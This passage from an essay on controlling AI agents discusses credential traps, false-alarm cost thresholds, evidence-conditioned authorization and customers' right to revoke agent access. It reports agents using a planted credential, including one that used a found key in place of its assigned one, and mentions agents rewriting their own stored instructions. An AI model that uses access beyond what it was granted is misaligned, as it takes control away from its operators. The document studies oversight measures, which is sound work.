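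Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system but did not ask whether others needed a similar safeguard. A company can easily make the same mistake after an agent's error by banning only the command the agent misused and leaving its credential as broad as before.

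### What a wrong stop costs

Automatic stops also trigger when nothing serious is wrong. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a fake credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. The trap caught three attacking agents within a minute of offering them the bait, blocked their next 58 requests and did not affect other agents' access. In another run, an agent with a legitimate job lost its access because it found the planted credential and used it instead of the correct one it already had.

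The researchers count this as a false alarm, and it was one if judged by the agent's intentions. An administrator might disagree, because an agent that uses a key it found instead of the one it was given is behaving much like the agent at PocketOS. The experiment was small, and the agents' own mistakes and the limits on how much they could do in each run decided as many outcomes as the trap did. It is evidence that such a trap can work, but not a measure of how often one gives a false alarm.

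A rough calculation can show how many false alarms are worth accepting. If *C* is the cost of stopping an agent wrongly and *L* the loss from letting a faulty one continue, a stop is worthwhile when the share of alarms that are real exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose stopping the invoice agent by mistake costs $100 in staff time, and a faulty agent could lose $2,000 before the next morning. The company should stop the agent even if only 5% of alarms are real. The threshold is higher for an agent that isolates infected computers at night. While it is off, there might be a 1% chance of an attack that costs $500,000, an expected cost of $5,000. If it is faulty, it might needlessly isolate ten workstations at $300 each. An automatic stop is then worthwhile only if more than 62.5% of alarms are real, so for less certain alarms the company should wake an analyst and leave the agent running.

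An attacker might also trigger the stop just before an attack. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave a database partly moved, or a firewall with its old rules deleted and the new ones not yet added. Agents should do such work in steps that each leave the system usable.

The company can often reduce the agent's authority instead of shutting it down. An invoice agent that can only propose payments keeps most of its value while someone investigates, and undoing the restriction after a false alarm takes a few clicks. The person on duty should be able to impose the restriction without asking anyone, but lifting it should require the approval of the agent's owner.

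### Authority that lapses when the evidence does

All the methods so far depend on a person or an alarm noticing a fault. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that authority should also shrink when the reasons for granting it stop applying, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The proposal separates whether evidence is genuine from whether it still applies. Suppose an invoice agent was allowed to act alone after making 600 correct payments, and its supplier then replaces the model. The record is still genuine, but it describes the old model. Under Shajari's scheme, software tracks which evidence supports each permission and under what conditions. When a condition fails, the agent keeps only the authority that the remaining evidence supports. New evidence can restore the rest, but never beyond a limit set by the owner.

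Changes outside the agent can also be a reason to reduce its authority. In Shajari's main example, evidence from calm markets supports letting an agent trade alone. When prices begin to swing sharply, the agent may make only simulated trades below $1,000, with human approval, although its model and tools have not changed. An agent could also lose authority if it rewrites its own stored instructions or learns a new skill.

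The scheme also covers approved actions still waiting in a queue. Each change in an agent's authority gets a new version number, and each approved action carries the number under which it was approved. If an order is approved under version 41 and the agent's limit is lowered before the order goes out, the version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the order. The agent has to request approval again under the new limit.

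Shajari tested this only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker, where the gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The test does not show what happens to an order that a real broker has already accepted. The scheme also depends on someone listing the right conditions and on the software detecting when they change, so it would fail if a supplier updated its model without announcing it.

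Withdrawing authority after each model change could also leave the agent unable to act alone for much of the time. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month needs about 18 days to collect 600 new results. If its supplier changes the model every month, the agent would act alone for only about 12 days in 30. The company can shorten the wait by testing the new version on old invoices that staff have already checked, provided that the supplier keeps the previous model available in the meantime. For small payments under a cap, it may be enough to check a larger random sample for a month. For actions that are hard to reverse, it seems right to withdraw the authority until there is new evidence.

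### A customer's right to revoke

A company can build its own shutdown procedure, but a customer who lets an agent use her account on a website depends on the controls that the site and the agent's provider offer. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a right for account holders to let an automated agent use the privileges they already have. The delegation would be limited in scope, the agent would act as the customer's representative, and she could withdraw the delegation at any time.

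Under the proposal, a customer could end an agent's access without closing her account. Revoking access should invalidate the agent's credentials, stop its pending actions and, where the rules require it, make the provider delete her data. She would also get a log of what the agent did and when. The provider would be liable if its agent kept acting after she revoked its access. At present, a customer who removes an agent from her phone may still have to tell her bank that its access has ended.

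Zhang and Xu use an economic model with three parties: the user, the agent's provider and the platform. In the model, users and providers invest too little in making agents work well if the platform can exclude them at will, but the platform and other people bear some of the harm if users can bring in any agent. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still block an unsafe or uncertified one. Their simulations illustrate the model's assumptions and don't estimate what would happen in a real market.

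The proposal would also let a platform suspend a certified agent immediately in an emergency, but the platform would have to record its technical reasons and limit how long the suspension lasts. When the risk is disputed or the provider can fix it, the provider should get notice, a chance to correct the fault and a way to appeal. This seems a fair way to divide the burden of false alarms, because a customer whose agent loses access the day before her rent is due can't tell whether the alarm was justified.

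Stopping pending actions is the hardest part of the right to deliver. A website can refuse new requests from an agent whose access the customer has withdrawn, but it can't call back a payment that another company has accepted. For that part of the right to be of much use, the companies that carry out the actions would also have to offer a way to cancel them.
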